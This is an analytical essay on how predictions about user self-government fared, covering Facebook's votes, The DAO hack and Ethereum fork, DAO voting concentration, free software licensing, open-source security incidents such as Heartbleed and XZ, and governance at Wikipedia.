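Facebook's rule required 30 percent of users to vote, and the best turnout was about a hundredth of that. Because the threshold was a percentage, the number of voters needed grew fivefold as Facebook grew. By December 2012 it was more than double the number of Americans who had voted in that year's presidential election. In 2009 the company had said it would consider lowering the threshold, but it was still 30 percent three years later.

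Facebook's December 2012 ballot included a proposal to end user voting, which *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012) describes as a referendum to strip users of their power to approve or reject changes. More than 20,000 comments had forced the vote, according to the Daily Dot. Although 589,141 people voted to keep the existing rules, Facebook dropped the voting. Elliot Schrage, the vice president who announced the result, noted that less than one percent of users had taken part despite emails and notices in their news feeds, though the actual figure was less than a tenth of one percent.

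Facebook had a fair point, since it would be odd for 300,000 people to decide the privacy rules for 900 million, and people who vote on terms of service are not typical users. But the low turnout is weaker evidence about users' interest than Facebook suggested, because anyone who did the arithmetic could see that voting was pointless. Nobody knows how many would have voted if the threshold had been one percent. The votes therefore did not test whether users would have governed Facebook sensibly. The forecast that users would hold power over its rules failed, because the company got its way both times voters disagreed with it.

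### The DAO

The DAO's builders wanted an organization in which no company could do this. They used Ethereum, a blockchain that started in 2015. A blockchain is a ledger that thousands of computers keep in identical copies, so that no single owner can alter it. Ethereum's computers also run programs that hold and pay out its currency, ether. A "decentralized autonomous organization", or DAO, is a set of such programs that holds money and carries out its members' votes. Members own tokens, and each token usually carries one vote.

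Slock.it, a German startup, wrote the code for an investment fund of this kind and called it The DAO. According to Brave New Coin's *SEC looks into token sales; ICOs subject to US security laws*, The DAO sold about 1.15 billion tokens between April 30 and May 28, 2016. It raised about 12 million ether, which was then worth about $150 million and made up roughly a seventh of all the ether in existence.

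The fund had no directors. A contractor would propose a project, the token holders would vote, and the program would pay if the proposal won. Holders of at least 20 percent of all tokens had to take part in a vote, and more for larger payments. Curators picked by Slock.it checked who the contractors were. A holder who disliked a decision could leave with a share of the money. Under the fund's terms, the code was the agreement and any description in English was only an explanation.

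People were already worrying about weaknesses in the code in late May. On June 17 someone used the rule about leaving to drain the fund. In outline, the attack worked like this:

1. The attacker's program, which owned tokens, asked to leave with its share, say 100 ether.
2. The DAO's program sent the money first and only afterwards reduced the attacker's balance.
3. On Ethereum, a payment can set off code belonging to whoever receives it. The attacker's code used that moment to ask to leave again.
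4. The balance still stood at 100, so The DAO's program sent another 100, and the cycle repeated.

The DAO's code sent ether before recording the withdrawal, so an attacker could keep requesting the same sum before the first withdrawal was recorded. The attacker took 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund. The fund's exit rules locked up that money for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to argue about what to do.

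Slock.it's founders and many of Ethereum's developers proposed a hard fork, a software change that makes the new version's ledger incompatible with the old version. The new version would make a one-time exception, moving the ether to a program from which token holders could get refunds. In an informal vote of ether owners, more than 85 percent of the vote favored the fork, though those who voted held only about 5 percent of all ether. On July 20, 2016, most of the people running Ethereum's computers installed the new version. A minority refused and continued the original ledger, in which the attacker kept the ether, under the name Ethereum Classic.

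### Did "code is law" survive?

Lessig had used "code is law" as a warning that whoever writes the software sets the rules. Ethereum enthusiasts turned it into a promise that nobody could bend the rules once the software was running. By that standard the attacker had done nothing wrong. In an open letter, an anonymous writer claiming to be the attacker made this argument and threatened to sue anyone who reversed the withdrawals.

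The fork broke the literal promise. The code had run as written, people disliked the result, and enough of them agreed to change it. The fund held a large share of all ether, which surely contributed to this, because many of the people deciding on the rescue had lost money. American law also applied, regardless of the code. In July 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that The DAO's tokens had been securities, subject to rules written in the 1930s, but it brought no charges.

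Defenders of the idea can point out that no court or company ordered the fork. Each operator chose whether to install it, and the dissenters kept using the original ledger. The fork has also remained an exception. In 2017 a bug froze about half a million ether belonging to users of Parity, a digital wallet, and a proposal to recover it failed. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit, and Ethereum's developers did not reverse the theft. "Code is law" held in part, as a strong habit that people can break if enough of them want to. The DAO never funded a project, so it did not test the claim that token holders would invest well without managers.

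### Who holds the votes now

Thousands of DAOs followed, many of them running financial services on Ethereum. Their votes are public, so researchers can measure who has power. Token holders usually have to register their tokens before voting or delegate their votes to someone who follows the proposals for them.

*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined 54 DAOs as they stood in October 2026. In the typical DAO, the largest delegate held 42 percent of the delegated votes, the two largest together held a majority, and the ten largest held 98 percent. Typical turnout was 4.3 percent of all tokens. The paper also compared each DAO's quorum, the minimum vote for a result to count, with the votes its delegates held. In 24 DAOs, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone. In 11, the quorum was higher than all the delegated votes combined, so no proposal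 could pass until holders delegated more. In 14, a quorum was possible but needed more than one delegate. The other five had unusable data.

Delegates with enough votes to meet a quorum can still lose, and Madhwal and colleagues stress that large delegates need not act together or against other members. Their figures therefore support the first half of Michels's iron law, that a small minority comes to control the organization, but not the second half, that its interests prevail over the members'. Shareholders in a company also get more votes if they own more shares, so the concentration of votes in a DAO is surprising only compared with the promise of rule by users.

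Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied 48 active DAOs with large treasuries and found that the top ten holders had more than half the voting power in 39 of them. Some of this concentration comes from rules that were meant to help, such as requiring holders to register their tokens before voting. In DAOs with this requirement, holders had registered only 21 percent of eligible tokens on average. Many of the rest sat on exchanges, which mostly do not vote. When Binance, the largest exchange, registered tokens on the trading service Uniswap in 2022, an outcry led it to withdraw.

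Staking, which requires voters to lock up their tokens for a time, is a clearer example of a good rule with a bad side effect. Some DAOs require it because an attacker could otherwise buy tokens, vote to pay out the treasury and then sell the tokens. Pahari and colleagues found that no DAO with this rule had suffered such an attack. But some DAOs lock tokens for up to four years, and many holders prefer to give theirs to a middleman, who locks them, pays the holders most of the income and keeps the votes. Convex, one such middleman, controls 53 percent of the votes in Curve, a large currency exchange.

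### Thresholds and fake voters

Under both Facebook's rule and the DAOs' quorums, the turnout threshold mostly decides who wins when people don't vote. If it is high, not voting helps whoever wants the vote to fail, which at Facebook was the company. DRepTalk's *Ikigai's ₳103,000 reimbursement goes unpaid for the third time* describes a case from Cardano, another blockchain, in the autumn of 2026. Delegates voted 129 to five for a small refund, but it failed because the yes votes came to 65.2 percent of all delegated voting power and the rule required 67.

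If the threshold is low, a handful of people can decide for everybody. In October 2026 Abracadabra, a lending service that once held more than $6 billion, passed a proposal to shut itself down on the second attempt. Harrison (2026), in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*, reports that Abracadabra had first cut the quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million, worth about $26,000. Anyone with that much money could have met the quorum alone. No threshold avoids both problems when only a few percent of members vote.

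Giving each person one vote also requires knowing who the voters are. ICANN tried to verify them by letter, and Facebook relied on its accounts. Token voting avoids the problem, because a person who splits a thousand tokens among fifty wallets still has a thousand votes, but it gives the rich more say. Adding an identity check to token voting puts people off. Goldfinch, a lending DAO, requires one before voting, and its holders have registered 0.43 percent of the tokens. Informal ballots also have trouble identifying voters. In 2025 a Discord poll in Nepal helped to choose a prime minister, though nobody knew exactly who had voted.

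### Bad design or a bad idea

Supporters of user government reply that these schemes failed because of bad design. Klein (2001), in *The feasibility of global democracy*, argued that ICANN's election had cast doubt on the sceptics' strongest claims and worked well enough to be worth improving. Courtney (2001), in *NAIS Report Released*, announced a study in which academics and campaigning groups also called for ICANN to commit to a public voice. The argument is strong for ICANN, which overwhelmed its own server and never held a second election. It is stronger still for Facebook, because hardly any organization could get 300 million people to vote in a week, as its rule required.

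DAO researchers make the same argument with more evidence. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) notes that a popular voting site lets people sort delegates by voting power, which tends to help the biggest. It proposes matching token holders with delegates who share their views. Most DAOs let a holder name only one delegate, but Pahari and colleagues recommend letting holders split their votes among several. The only DAO in their sample that allowed this, 0x, was also the only one where delegation had made power less concentrated, though one case is weak evidence.

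Another fix would be to poll a random sample of users. A sample of 1,000 would have shown what all Facebook users thought to within about three percentage points, which the votes of the 668,872 people who chose to take part could not do. A company can also afford to check the identity of 1,000 people, and a sample needs no turnout threshold. But the result would have bound Facebook only if Facebook had agreed, and companies that have since asked the public how AI models should behave have kept the final decision too.

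Investors in DAOs disagree about direct democracy. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, quotes Ali Yahya of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who thinks the past ten years have shown that "direct democracy is a bad idea". Other investors want to try it again.

Better design could probably fix much of what went wrong with turnout and some of the trouble with identity, but it would not have solved the problem of who could change the rules. ICANN's other directors and Facebook's management could abolish the vote whenever they liked, and both did so soon after it became inconvenient. DAOs do better because token holders can amend the rules themselves, although in practice the largest holders decide. Ethereum's dissenters could also copy the software and the ledger and carry on without the majority, which the 589,141 people who voted against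 Facebook's last change had no way to do.

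## Free software and open source

The minority who kept the original Ethereum running in 2016 needed nobody's permission because its software was open source, so anyone could read, change and share the code. Since the 1980s, programmers had predicted that this freedom would move power from software companies to users, and one of them had written a copyright license to preserve that freedom.

### Three forecasts

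Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into instructions for the machine. Someone who has only those instructions can run the program but can hardly repair it. IBM used to give its customers the source code, since better programs helped it sell more computers. By the early 1980s, more companies were keeping their source code secret and selling programs as products.

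Richard Stallman resigned from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory to write GNU, a free replacement for Unix, the operating system that AT&T licensed to universities and firms. In *The GNU Manifesto* (Stallman, 1985), he predicted that users would no longer be "at the mercy of one programmer or company", because anyone who needed a change could make it or hire someone to do so. He also expected that companies could support themselves by selling service for free programs, and that programmers would earn less. He sketched a tax on computers to fund software, with taxpayers voting on the rate and each vote weighted by the tax paid, much as votes in a DAO are weighted by tokens.

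In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) cared more about quality than freedom. By then thousands of people were working on Linux, which a Finnish student, Linus Torvalds, had begun in 1991. Linux is a kernel, the core of an operating system, and it filled the biggest gap in GNU. Torvalds published new versions constantly and took corrections from anyone. Raymond compared this method to a bazaar. He compared the usual method, in which a small team works in private until the product is ready, to building a cathedral. He tried the bazaar method on a small email program of his own and reported that it worked.

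Raymond's best-known claim is "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which he called Linus's Law. Users run a program on different machines and for different purposes, so a thousand users run into faults that ten testers would miss. Testers have to report to a coordinator but don't need to consult one another, so adding more of them creates little extra work. He concluded that closed software "cannot win an evolutionary arms race" against communities that can put far more skilled time into a problem.

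Moglen, a Columbia law professor who worked unpaid as general counsel of Stallman's Free Software Foundation, was the boldest of the three. In *Anarchism Triumphant*, Moglen (1999) declared that when it came to making good software, "anarchism won". He allowed that proprietary programs might survive where their appeal was too narrow to attract volunteers, but he expected the rules of ownership for software, music and news to collapse. The journal version called free software the first step in the "withering away" of intellectual property.

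Some of his minor predictions are easy to check. Unlike Lessig, he expected the recording industry's new protection standard to fail, and by 2001 it had. He said the industry would soon have nothing to offer that people couldn't get better for free, but most listeners now pay for streaming or hear advertisements. He also invited readers to check in twenty-five years whether the Chinese Communist Party still existed, and when that period ended in May 2024, the party was still in power.

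### Using copyright against itself

Stallman's license, the GNU General Public License or GPL, is the main example of copyleft. It lets anyone use and change a work if they pass on the same freedom when they distribute it. It works like this:

1. Copyright law gives the author of a program the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it.
2. The author publishes the source code and gives everyone permission to do all of these things.
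3. The permission has a condition. Anyone who distributes a program that contains or derives from the original must license the whole of it on the same terms and supply the source code.
4. Anyone who ignores the condition loses the permission, and the author can then sue for ordinary copyright infringement.

In 2003 programmers found Linux inside a popular home router from Linksys, which Cisco had just bought. Linux's license required Cisco to publish the source code, and volunteers turned it into OpenWrt, a free system that now runs on routers from many manufacturers. Permissive licenses, such as MIT and BSD, don't require companies to share the source code of their modified versions. Sony could therefore build the PlayStation 4's operating system on free BSD code and keep its own version closed.

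Moglen described the result as a commons "to which anyone may add but from which no one may subtract". He knew that it rested on copyright, so his subtitle, *Free Software and the Death of Copyright*, is odd. If copyright died, a company could improve GNU code and release the compiled program without its source code, and nobody would have legal grounds to object.

The third step doesn't apply to online services, because their owners don't distribute the software. The GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* describes a developer, D, who improves a free program that is mainly useful on servers. If D distributes copies, the GPL requires D to share the improvements. If D only lets the public use the program on a server, D doesn't have to share the code, because nobody receives a copy. The Open Source Initiative's *GNU Affero GPL version 3 and the “ASP loophole”* explains that using a web service does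 not count as distribution under the GPL or the other open-source licenses of the time.

The Affero GPL also requires those who modify a program to offer the source code to people who use it over a network. This returns D's improvements to the commons but does much less for the users. The GNU Project admits that having the code does not let people control what someone else's server does with their data, or what other programs run there. It saw no way to solve this with a license and advised people to refuse services that do their computing for them, but few have done so.

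### Where the code runs and what it is worth

Raymond and Moglen were right about much of the world's computing. Linux has run all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers since November 2017, according to Command Linux's *Linux In TOP 500 Supercomputers Statistics 2026*. It also runs most web servers and, inside Android, most of the world's phones. Black Duck, which sells tools for checking code, found open-source components in 98 percent of the 947 commercial codebases it audited, according to Digital IT News' *Black Duck 2026 OSSRA Report*.

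Proprietary software did not disappear, though Moglen had expected it to. Microsoft and Apple still supply the operating systems of most desktop and laptop computers, and both are among the most valuable companies in the world. Most commercial programs are now proprietary products that contain a great deal of free code.

*The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper by the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimates what it would cost to replace widely used open-source software. According to The Decoder's *Study*, the economists used one dataset of the open-source packages companies build into their products and another of the packages that run on company websites. They estimated that paying programmers to write all the widely used packages again, once, would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that uses a package had to write its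 own, they estimated, the cost would be $8.8 trillion. A package that cost $1 million to write and had 2,000 corporate users would add $1 million to the first figure and $2 billion to the second.

The second figure made the headlines, along with the claim that companies would otherwise spend 3.5 times as much on software. Chad Whitacre, who worked for the software company Sentry, rejected both in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”* (2024), pointing out that without open source most companies would buy a program from a vendor instead of writing their own. An appendix to the paper tried that assumption and got $177 million. Whitacre's objection is fair, but $177 million is also hard to believe, because as a one-time sum it would not cover the cost of writing the packages once. The $4.15 billion figure depends on the fewest assumptions, though it leaves out operating systems, including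 Linux.

In June 2025 Nagle gave a new estimate of $9 trillion. He was by then advising the Linux Foundation, which had sponsored the 2024 paper. SiliconANGLE's *Research shows open source fuels economic growth, AI innovation* (2025) says the figure adds the programming time companies save to the profits they make from open source. Whitacre's question about what they would otherwise have done also applies to the time saved.

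### Who writes it, and who pays them

The same economists found that about 3,000 people, 5 percent of the developers in their data, had produced 96 percent of the larger value. These developers worked across many projects, so a few hits do not explain the concentration. The finding is consistent with Michels's theory, but writing most of the code is different from ruling the other contributors.

Linux has the best records on who has the power to accept changes. Each change goes to a maintainer in charge of one part of the kernel, who signs it and passes it up towards Torvalds. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counted 14,344 changes from 2,141 developers in one ten-week cycle, and grouped by employer both the authors and the maintainers who signed.

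| Employer | Share of changes written | Share of maintainers' signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Google | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| Red Hat | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| AMD | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| Microsoft | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Meta | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| Arm | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| No employer | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Unknown | 9.8% | 3.1% |

Even if everyone whose employment is unknown was a volunteer, volunteers wrote less than 14 percent of the changes. Maintainers at five companies signed nearly half of them. No single company dominates, and the 227 known employers include fierce competitors. Microsoft, whose staff wrote worried memos about Linux in 1998, is now one of the larger contributors. Roughly 300 newcomers still contribute to each release, though most don't stay. Of the 5,424 people who first contributed between 2019 and 2022, 36 percent never contributed to another release, and just under 20 percent were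 still active in 2025.

Stallman correctly predicted that companies could support themselves by selling services for free software. Red Hat, the best known, sold support for Linux, and IBM bought the company for $34 billion in 2019. He also expected programmers' pay to fall, but it did not, largely because companies that make their money from chips, advertising or cloud services pay people to write free code.

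Richard Stallman's central forecast, that users would control their own computing, came true for users who employ programmers. Google and Meta, for example, can change Linux whenever they need to.

### Phones and servers

An Android phone runs more free software than Stallman could have hoped for in 1985, but its owner usually can't change it. The GPL obliges the manufacturer to publish its version of the Linux kernel, but not to make a phone that will start a different one. The Free Software Foundation tried to close this gap in 2007 with the GPL's third version, which requires makers of consumer devices to provide whatever is needed to install changed software. Torvalds disliked that rule and kept Linux on the second version.

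Much of the rest of Android is open source too, but Google's app store and most of its own apps are not. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly because it had required phone makers who wanted the store to promise not to sell devices running unapproved variants of Android. In August 2025 Google announced that certified Android phones would block apps from developers it had not identified, starting in four countries in September 2026. After protests, it promised to let experienced users bypass the block. The iPhone also contains open-source components, but their licenses let Apple keep the rest closed and control which apps people can install.

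Users of cloud services don't even have a copy of the program. Their email, photographs and office documents sit on Linux servers that only the provider can alter. In 2006, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier opened Cato Unbound's debate with Barlow and Raymond with an essay warning of private meeting places "made rich by unpaid or marginally paid labor". Private owners did profit most, as he predicted, although they pay for some of the labor, as with Linux. Moglen had also made his prediction conditional, writing that the media owners' reign was nearly over unless they had technology that disabled users and surveillance that logged every reader. Locked phones and streaming services provide a good deal of both.

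Stallman's forecast about power has therefore held for companies, governments with technical staff, and individuals willing to run their own machines, but not for the "everyone" in his manifesto.

### When nobody is looking

A flaw disclosed in April 2014 severely tested Raymond's claim about bugs. OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts web traffic, lets two computers check that a connection is still alive. One sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the same message back. A version released in March 2012 did not check whether the stated length was true. An attacker could send one letter, say that it was 64,000 letters long, and get back whatever was next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. The researchers who found the flaw named it Heartbleed. It had been in publicly readable code for two years and affected about half a million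 trusted websites.

When the Heartbleed bug was discovered, OpenSSL had one full-time programmer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Raymond argued that his law, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," had never applied because the eyeballs were missing. The wording allows that defense, but if every overlooked bug proves only that too few people were looking, no bug can refute the law. His essay also gave readers reason to expect that a widely used program would attract plenty of reviewers, which proved wrong for OpenSSL, one of the most widely used programs on the internet. Moglen had unintentionally explained why when he wrote, "Because I can fix it, I almost never have to," since someone else would already have done it. Thousands of companies had apparently also assumed that someone else would fix OpenSSL. After Heartbleed, large technology firms put several million dollars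 into a fund for neglected projects.

The 2024 vulnerability in XZ, a set of compression tools maintained by one tired volunteer, was planted deliberately. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements for about two years, while other accounts complained that he was too slow. He eventually shared control of the project with Jia Tan, who then hid a back door in it that could have let an attacker into a great many Linux servers. Raymond had praised this kind of handover. He took over an email program within weeks of sending its previous owner some corrections, once he had shown that he was "a safe pair of hands", and he advised programmers who lose interest in a project to find a competent successor.

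Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door about five weeks after its first release, because logging in to a test machine was taking half a second too long. He could trace the cause because the code was open to him. By then the back door had reached only test versions of the main Linux systems. By contrast, when Russian spies hid code in updates to SolarWinds' proprietary network software in 2020, about nine months passed before a victim noticed. Linus's Law held in part, since open code makes bugs easier to find for anyone who looks, but it doesn't provide funding for anyone to do so.

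Ordinary neglect is probably the larger problem. Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* reports that the average number of known vulnerabilities per codebase in Black Duck's audits rose from 280 to 581 in a year. Companies are using more components, and a few extreme cases pull the average up, but the median rose too. In November 2025 the maintainers of Ingress NGINX, which directs traffic into many companies' cloud systems, announced that they would retire it because only one or two people had been looking after it in their spare time.

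### Maintainers and AI

Raymond observed that the only scarce resource in open source is skilled attention. AI tools have made contributions easy to write, but somebody still has to check them. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program that moves data in billions of devices. He stopped paying rewards for bug reports at the end of January 2026, after a flood of AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist. A few months earlier, people had also used AI tools to find dozens of real bugs in curl, but they checked the results before reporting them.

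The Linux kernel has also been getting more patches than usual, a continuing pattern that Torvalds called "probably due to AI tooling" (LWN, *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc2*, 2026). But when LWN (2026) counted the changes waiting for version 7.1, only 105 of more than 12,000 had the tag that contributors use to declare AI help. Either many people leave the tag off or the tools are mostly helping them find things to fix. In July 2026 the maintainers argued about how much detail the tag should require. Mark Brown (2026), who signs more changes than almost anyone, told the kernel's mailing list that he wasn't sure the differences in quality came from the tool rather than from the skill of the person using it.

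Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, worry about the opposite problem, too little contact with users. In their model, a developer writes a package without knowing how good it will turn out, then decides whether to do the further work of publishing and maintaining it. The reward comes from people who use the package directly, read its documentation, notice its author and perhaps buy something. AI agents make software easier to write, which encourages new packages. But the agents also choose and install packages themselves, so fewer people see the author's pages, which discourages publishing.

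Which effect is larger depends on how much variety users lose. In the model, a user's expected benefit is the product of the packages' average quality, their ease of use, and their number raised to the power 1/σ, where σ measures how easily one package can replace another. If σ is 2 and the number of packages falls by 36 percent, the last term falls to the square root of 0.64, or 0.8, so AI would have to make packages 25 percent easier to use to offset the loss. Koren and colleagues conclude that wide use of AI agents makes people worse off when direct users are the only source of reward. If only professional programmers used AI, the model gives the opposite result, with more and better packages.

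Tailwind, a free toolkit for designing web pages, fits the pessimistic version. Downloads kept rising, but its creator said in January 2026 that visits to the documentation had fallen about 40 percent since early 2023 and revenue nearly 80 percent. Tailwind is only one company, and its business depended unusually heavily on visits to its site. The model is less relevant to Linux, because Intel's funding for its kernel programmers does not depend on documentation traffic. The risk is greatest for projects the size of XZ or Tailwind.

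### Companies that took the license back

Some companies released free software and later restricted its license. Typically, the company published a database or similar tool under a permissive license to win users and sold extras or hosting. Amazon or another cloud provider then offered the same program as a service and kept the revenue. The company responded by adopting a license that let people read the code but either barred competitors from selling it as a service or set conditions that no cloud provider would accept.

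| Company | Program | Change | Fork | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic | Elasticsearch, a search engine | January 2021 | OpenSearch, started by Amazon | Added the Affero GPL as an option in 2024 |
| HashiCorp | Terraform, which sets up cloud servers | August 2023 | OpenTofu, started by smaller rivals | Kept the new license; IBM bought it in 2025 |
| Redis | Redis, a fast database | March 2024 | Valkey, backed by Amazon, Google and Oracle | Added the Affero GPL as an option in May 2025 |

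A company cannot recall the open versions it has already published, so in each case others forked the last one, copying it and continuing development under a new name. Elastic partly reversed its decision within four years, and Redis did so after fourteen months. But those able to fork a large database within days were mostly the cloud providers that the new licenses were supposed to restrain.

Linux is safe from relicensing because thousands of people and companies own the copyright to their own pieces of it, and all of them would have to agree. But a company that makes contributors sign over broad rights can relicense even copyleft code. Whether a project stays free therefore depends on who holds the rights as well as on the license.

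### Who decides, and whether a split restrains them

Raymond thought open-source leaders had to govern by persuasion because they could not order volunteers around. Many projects began with one person in charge, and Linux still has one. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, had the half-joking title of "benevolent dictator for life". He gave up the role in 2018 after a bitter dispute over a small new feature, and the developers replaced him with an elected council of five.

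Debian, a Linux system that volunteers have assembled since 1993, went furthest towards formal democracy. Under its 1998 constitution, about a thousand developers elect a leader each year by ranked ballot. They can overrule the leader by a vote and change the constitution with a three-to-one majority. The constitution also states that nobody has to do any work for the project, so the leader has little power to give orders. Debian solved the problem of verifying voters' identities, which ICANN failed to solve, by requiring applicants to show their work and have existing members vouch for who they are. But Debian's millions of users cannot vote unless they become developers.

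Foundations hold trademarks and money for many other projects. Existing members of the Apache Software Foundation elect the individuals who can vote. At the Linux Foundation, which employs Torvalds, companies pay for membership, and the most expensive membership includes a board seat. Governments can enforce laws against such bodies as easily as against any company. In October 2024 the Linux kernel's leaders removed about a dozen Russians from the list of maintainers because of American sanctions, and Torvalds defended the decision.

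The right to fork has restrained leaders several times, including at Stallman's own organization. In 1997 programmers impatient with the Free Software Foundation's cautious management of the GNU compiler started their own version. It improved so much faster that the foundation adopted it as the official one in 1999. In 2010 most of the volunteers behind the office suite OpenOffice left its new owner, Oracle, and founded LibreOffice. Oracle gave up the original within a year.

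Leaving is much harder when a project changes quickly. A rival Linux would have to keep up with about 200 changes a day, and nobody has successfully split from Torvalds. Debian members who objected to a new startup system launched their own version, Devuan, in 2014, but most users stayed with Debian.

A fork can matter little when one company does most of the work, as has happened with web browsers. Netscape published its browser's code in 1998, and Raymond, who helped plan the release, called it a real-world test of his theory. By 2000 he judged it only a qualified success, since few outsiders had joined in. The code became Firefox, which had up to a third of the market around 2010 and has a few percent now. Google's Chrome, which is also built on open code, overtook it. Microsoft forked Chrome's open code for its own browser, but Google still decides most changes to the underlying version.

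A fork also copies only the code. WordPress, which runs more than 40 percent of websites, is licensed under the GPL. In September 2024 its co-founder Matt Mullenweg fell out with WP Engine, a hosting company, and cut off its access to a site he controls, where WordPress installations get their updates. WP Engine could legally have forked the program, but it went to court instead, and in December a judge ordered Mullenweg to restore its access.

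## Wikipedia and production without bosses

Companies now pay most of the people who write Linux, but hardly anyone earns money by writing Wikipedia, and no editor-in-chief assigns its articles. Yochai Benkler, then a law professor at New York University, thought free software was the first clear case of a much wider kind of production. He explained why it worked and where else it should work, so his theory is easier to check than most.

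### A third way to organize work

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase explained why firms exist. Hiring someone on the market for each piece of work means finding them, agreeing on a price and enforcing the contract. When that costs more than managing employees, people set up firms. The programmers who built Linux without pay had neither prices nor managers to direct their work.

Benkler (2002), in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, argued that markets and firms both lose information about people. A contract or job description has to state in advance what someone will do, so it leaves out, for example, that a certain bookkeeper is fascinated by Mars and would happily study its craters for fifteen minutes a week. People who choose their own tasks can use what they know about themselves. Benkler used the term "peer production" for many volunteers choosing their own work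 and sharing the result.

He saw a second gain in pooling more people and topics. If two firms each have five writers and five topics, each can try 25 pairings, for a total of 50. If all ten writers can work on all ten topics, there are 100 pairings, so the best match for each topic is likely to be better.

Economists mostly asked why anyone would work for free. Benkler thought this question became trivial once enough people could take part. An encyclopedia that needs 100,000 hours of work would take fifty full-time writers about a year, and all of them would need salaries. If 100,000 people each give one hour, enjoyment or a little pride is enough. In a 2001 draft of the article, he concluded that a project's total cost and complexity did not limit peer production. Three other things did:

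- Modularity. People must be able to divide the project into parts and work on them separately.
- Granularity. Most of the parts must be small, so that people with little time can help, though a mix of sizes is better because some people want to do more.
- Cheap integration. Someone or something must weed out bad contributions and fit the good ones together at low cost. If this is expensive, whoever does it will want to own the result, and the volunteers will lose interest.

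NASA's Clickworkers project met all three conditions. Volunteers marked craters on photographs of Mars, a task that took minutes, and 37 percent of the work came from people who took part only once. Software averaged many people's markings of the same crater to cancel out errors, and NASA excluded an art student who had drawn concentric circles for a class assignment. The averaged markings were almost indistinguishable from an experienced geologist's.

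Benkler expected peer production to work poorly for novels, since small independent pieces do not add up to one story. He also wrote, "I am not suggesting that peer production will supplant markets or firms."

Benkler made broader predictions in *The Wealth of Networks* (Benkler, 2006). He expected people to do more for themselves and with strangers, and to depend less on the owners of mass media. Anyone could raise a public concern, and communities of interest would pass the best observations up to widely read sites, so money would buy less attention than it did in television. Poor countries would gain from free software and open science, and ordinary people would take part in making culture again. He wrote that there was "no guarantee" of any of this, and that the choices of the next decade or so would matter a great deal.

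### From two dozen articles to 68 million

Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started Nupedia in 2000, before they founded Wikipedia in January 2001. Nupedia asked experts to write articles and put each one through seven stages of review. It had finished about two dozen when it closed in 2003. The two projects had the same goal and their work could be divided in the same way, so the comparison is good evidence for Benkler's third condition. On a wiki, anyone can edit a page and the software keeps every earlier version, so undoing vandalism takes less effort than committing it.

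By 2002 about 2,000 volunteers had written 30,000 Wikipedia articles, and Benkler could not say that the articles were systematically better or worse than those in the online Columbia Encyclopedia. The founders would have considered 100,000 articles a great success. Wikipedia now has 68 million articles across all its languages, and people viewed its pages 1.9 trillion times between 2015 and 2025, according to InternetUA's summary of a Guardian article (2026). Microsoft closed its encyclopedia, Encarta, in 2009, and Britannica stopped printing in 2012.

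Benkler wrote in *Peer Production and Cooperation* that mainstream economists had seen Wikipedia as "a curiosity at best". Robert McHenry, a former editor-in-chief of Britannica, argued in 2004 that open editing would drag good articles down towards mediocrity, and compared Wikipedia to a public restroom, whose visitors can't know who used it before them. In December 2005 the law professor Eric Goldman predicted that Wikipedia would fail within five years, because vandals and marketers would wear out the editors who cleaned up after them.

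The journal *Nature* tested McHenry's complaint the same month Goldman made his forecast. It sent experts pairs of articles on 42 scientific topics without saying which encyclopedia each came from. They found about four errors per article in Wikipedia and three in Britannica. Britannica disputed the method, and science is probably where Wikipedia is strongest. Quality elsewhere is uneven, partly because volunteers write about what interests them. *Countering underproduction of peer produced goods* (2025) cites a finding that over 40 percent of views on English Wikipedia went to articles that were worse than their popularity would suggest. Benkler explained how letting people choose their tasks can match tasks with the best volunteers, but his theory barely covers the tasks that readers care about and nobody chooses.

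Wikipedia still carries no advertising, partly because of its volunteers. In February 2002, after Sanger had mentioned the possibility of ads, many Spanish-speaking contributors copied their articles to a new site and continued working there. They needed no one's permission to copy the text because it was under a copyleft license. Wales then ruled out advertising. The nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation now pays for the servers and several hundred staff, mostly from small donations, and spends a little under $200 million a year.

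### Who governs the volunteers

Administrators can delete pages and block users. Shaw and Hill studied whether administrators become the entrenched minority that Michels's iron law predicts. They used every edit up to April 2010 on 683 of the largest wikis hosted by Wikia, a company Wales co-founded.

They looked for three signs as wikis grew. The first was that a wiki would become less likely to add administrators. Each time the number of registered contributors grew by a factor of about 2.7, the odds of adding an administrator fell by 19 percent, so for a wiki that grew from 100 contributors to 740, the odds would fall by about a third. The second was that administrators would do more of the governing, and at the margin a 1 percent rise in accounts went with a 3 percent rise in their administrative edits. The third was that administrators would more often undo the work of experienced contributors,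 and the same rise in accounts went with a 5 percent rise in these reversals.

The first two results are good evidence that a small group takes control. The third, meant to show that the group's interests diverge from everyone else's, is weaker evidence, since an administrator may undo an experienced person's edit simply because it is wrong. Shaw and Hill noted that some wikis were more democratic than others. An earlier study of Wikipedia itself, by the sociologist Piotr Konieczny, had concluded that it largely escaped the law.

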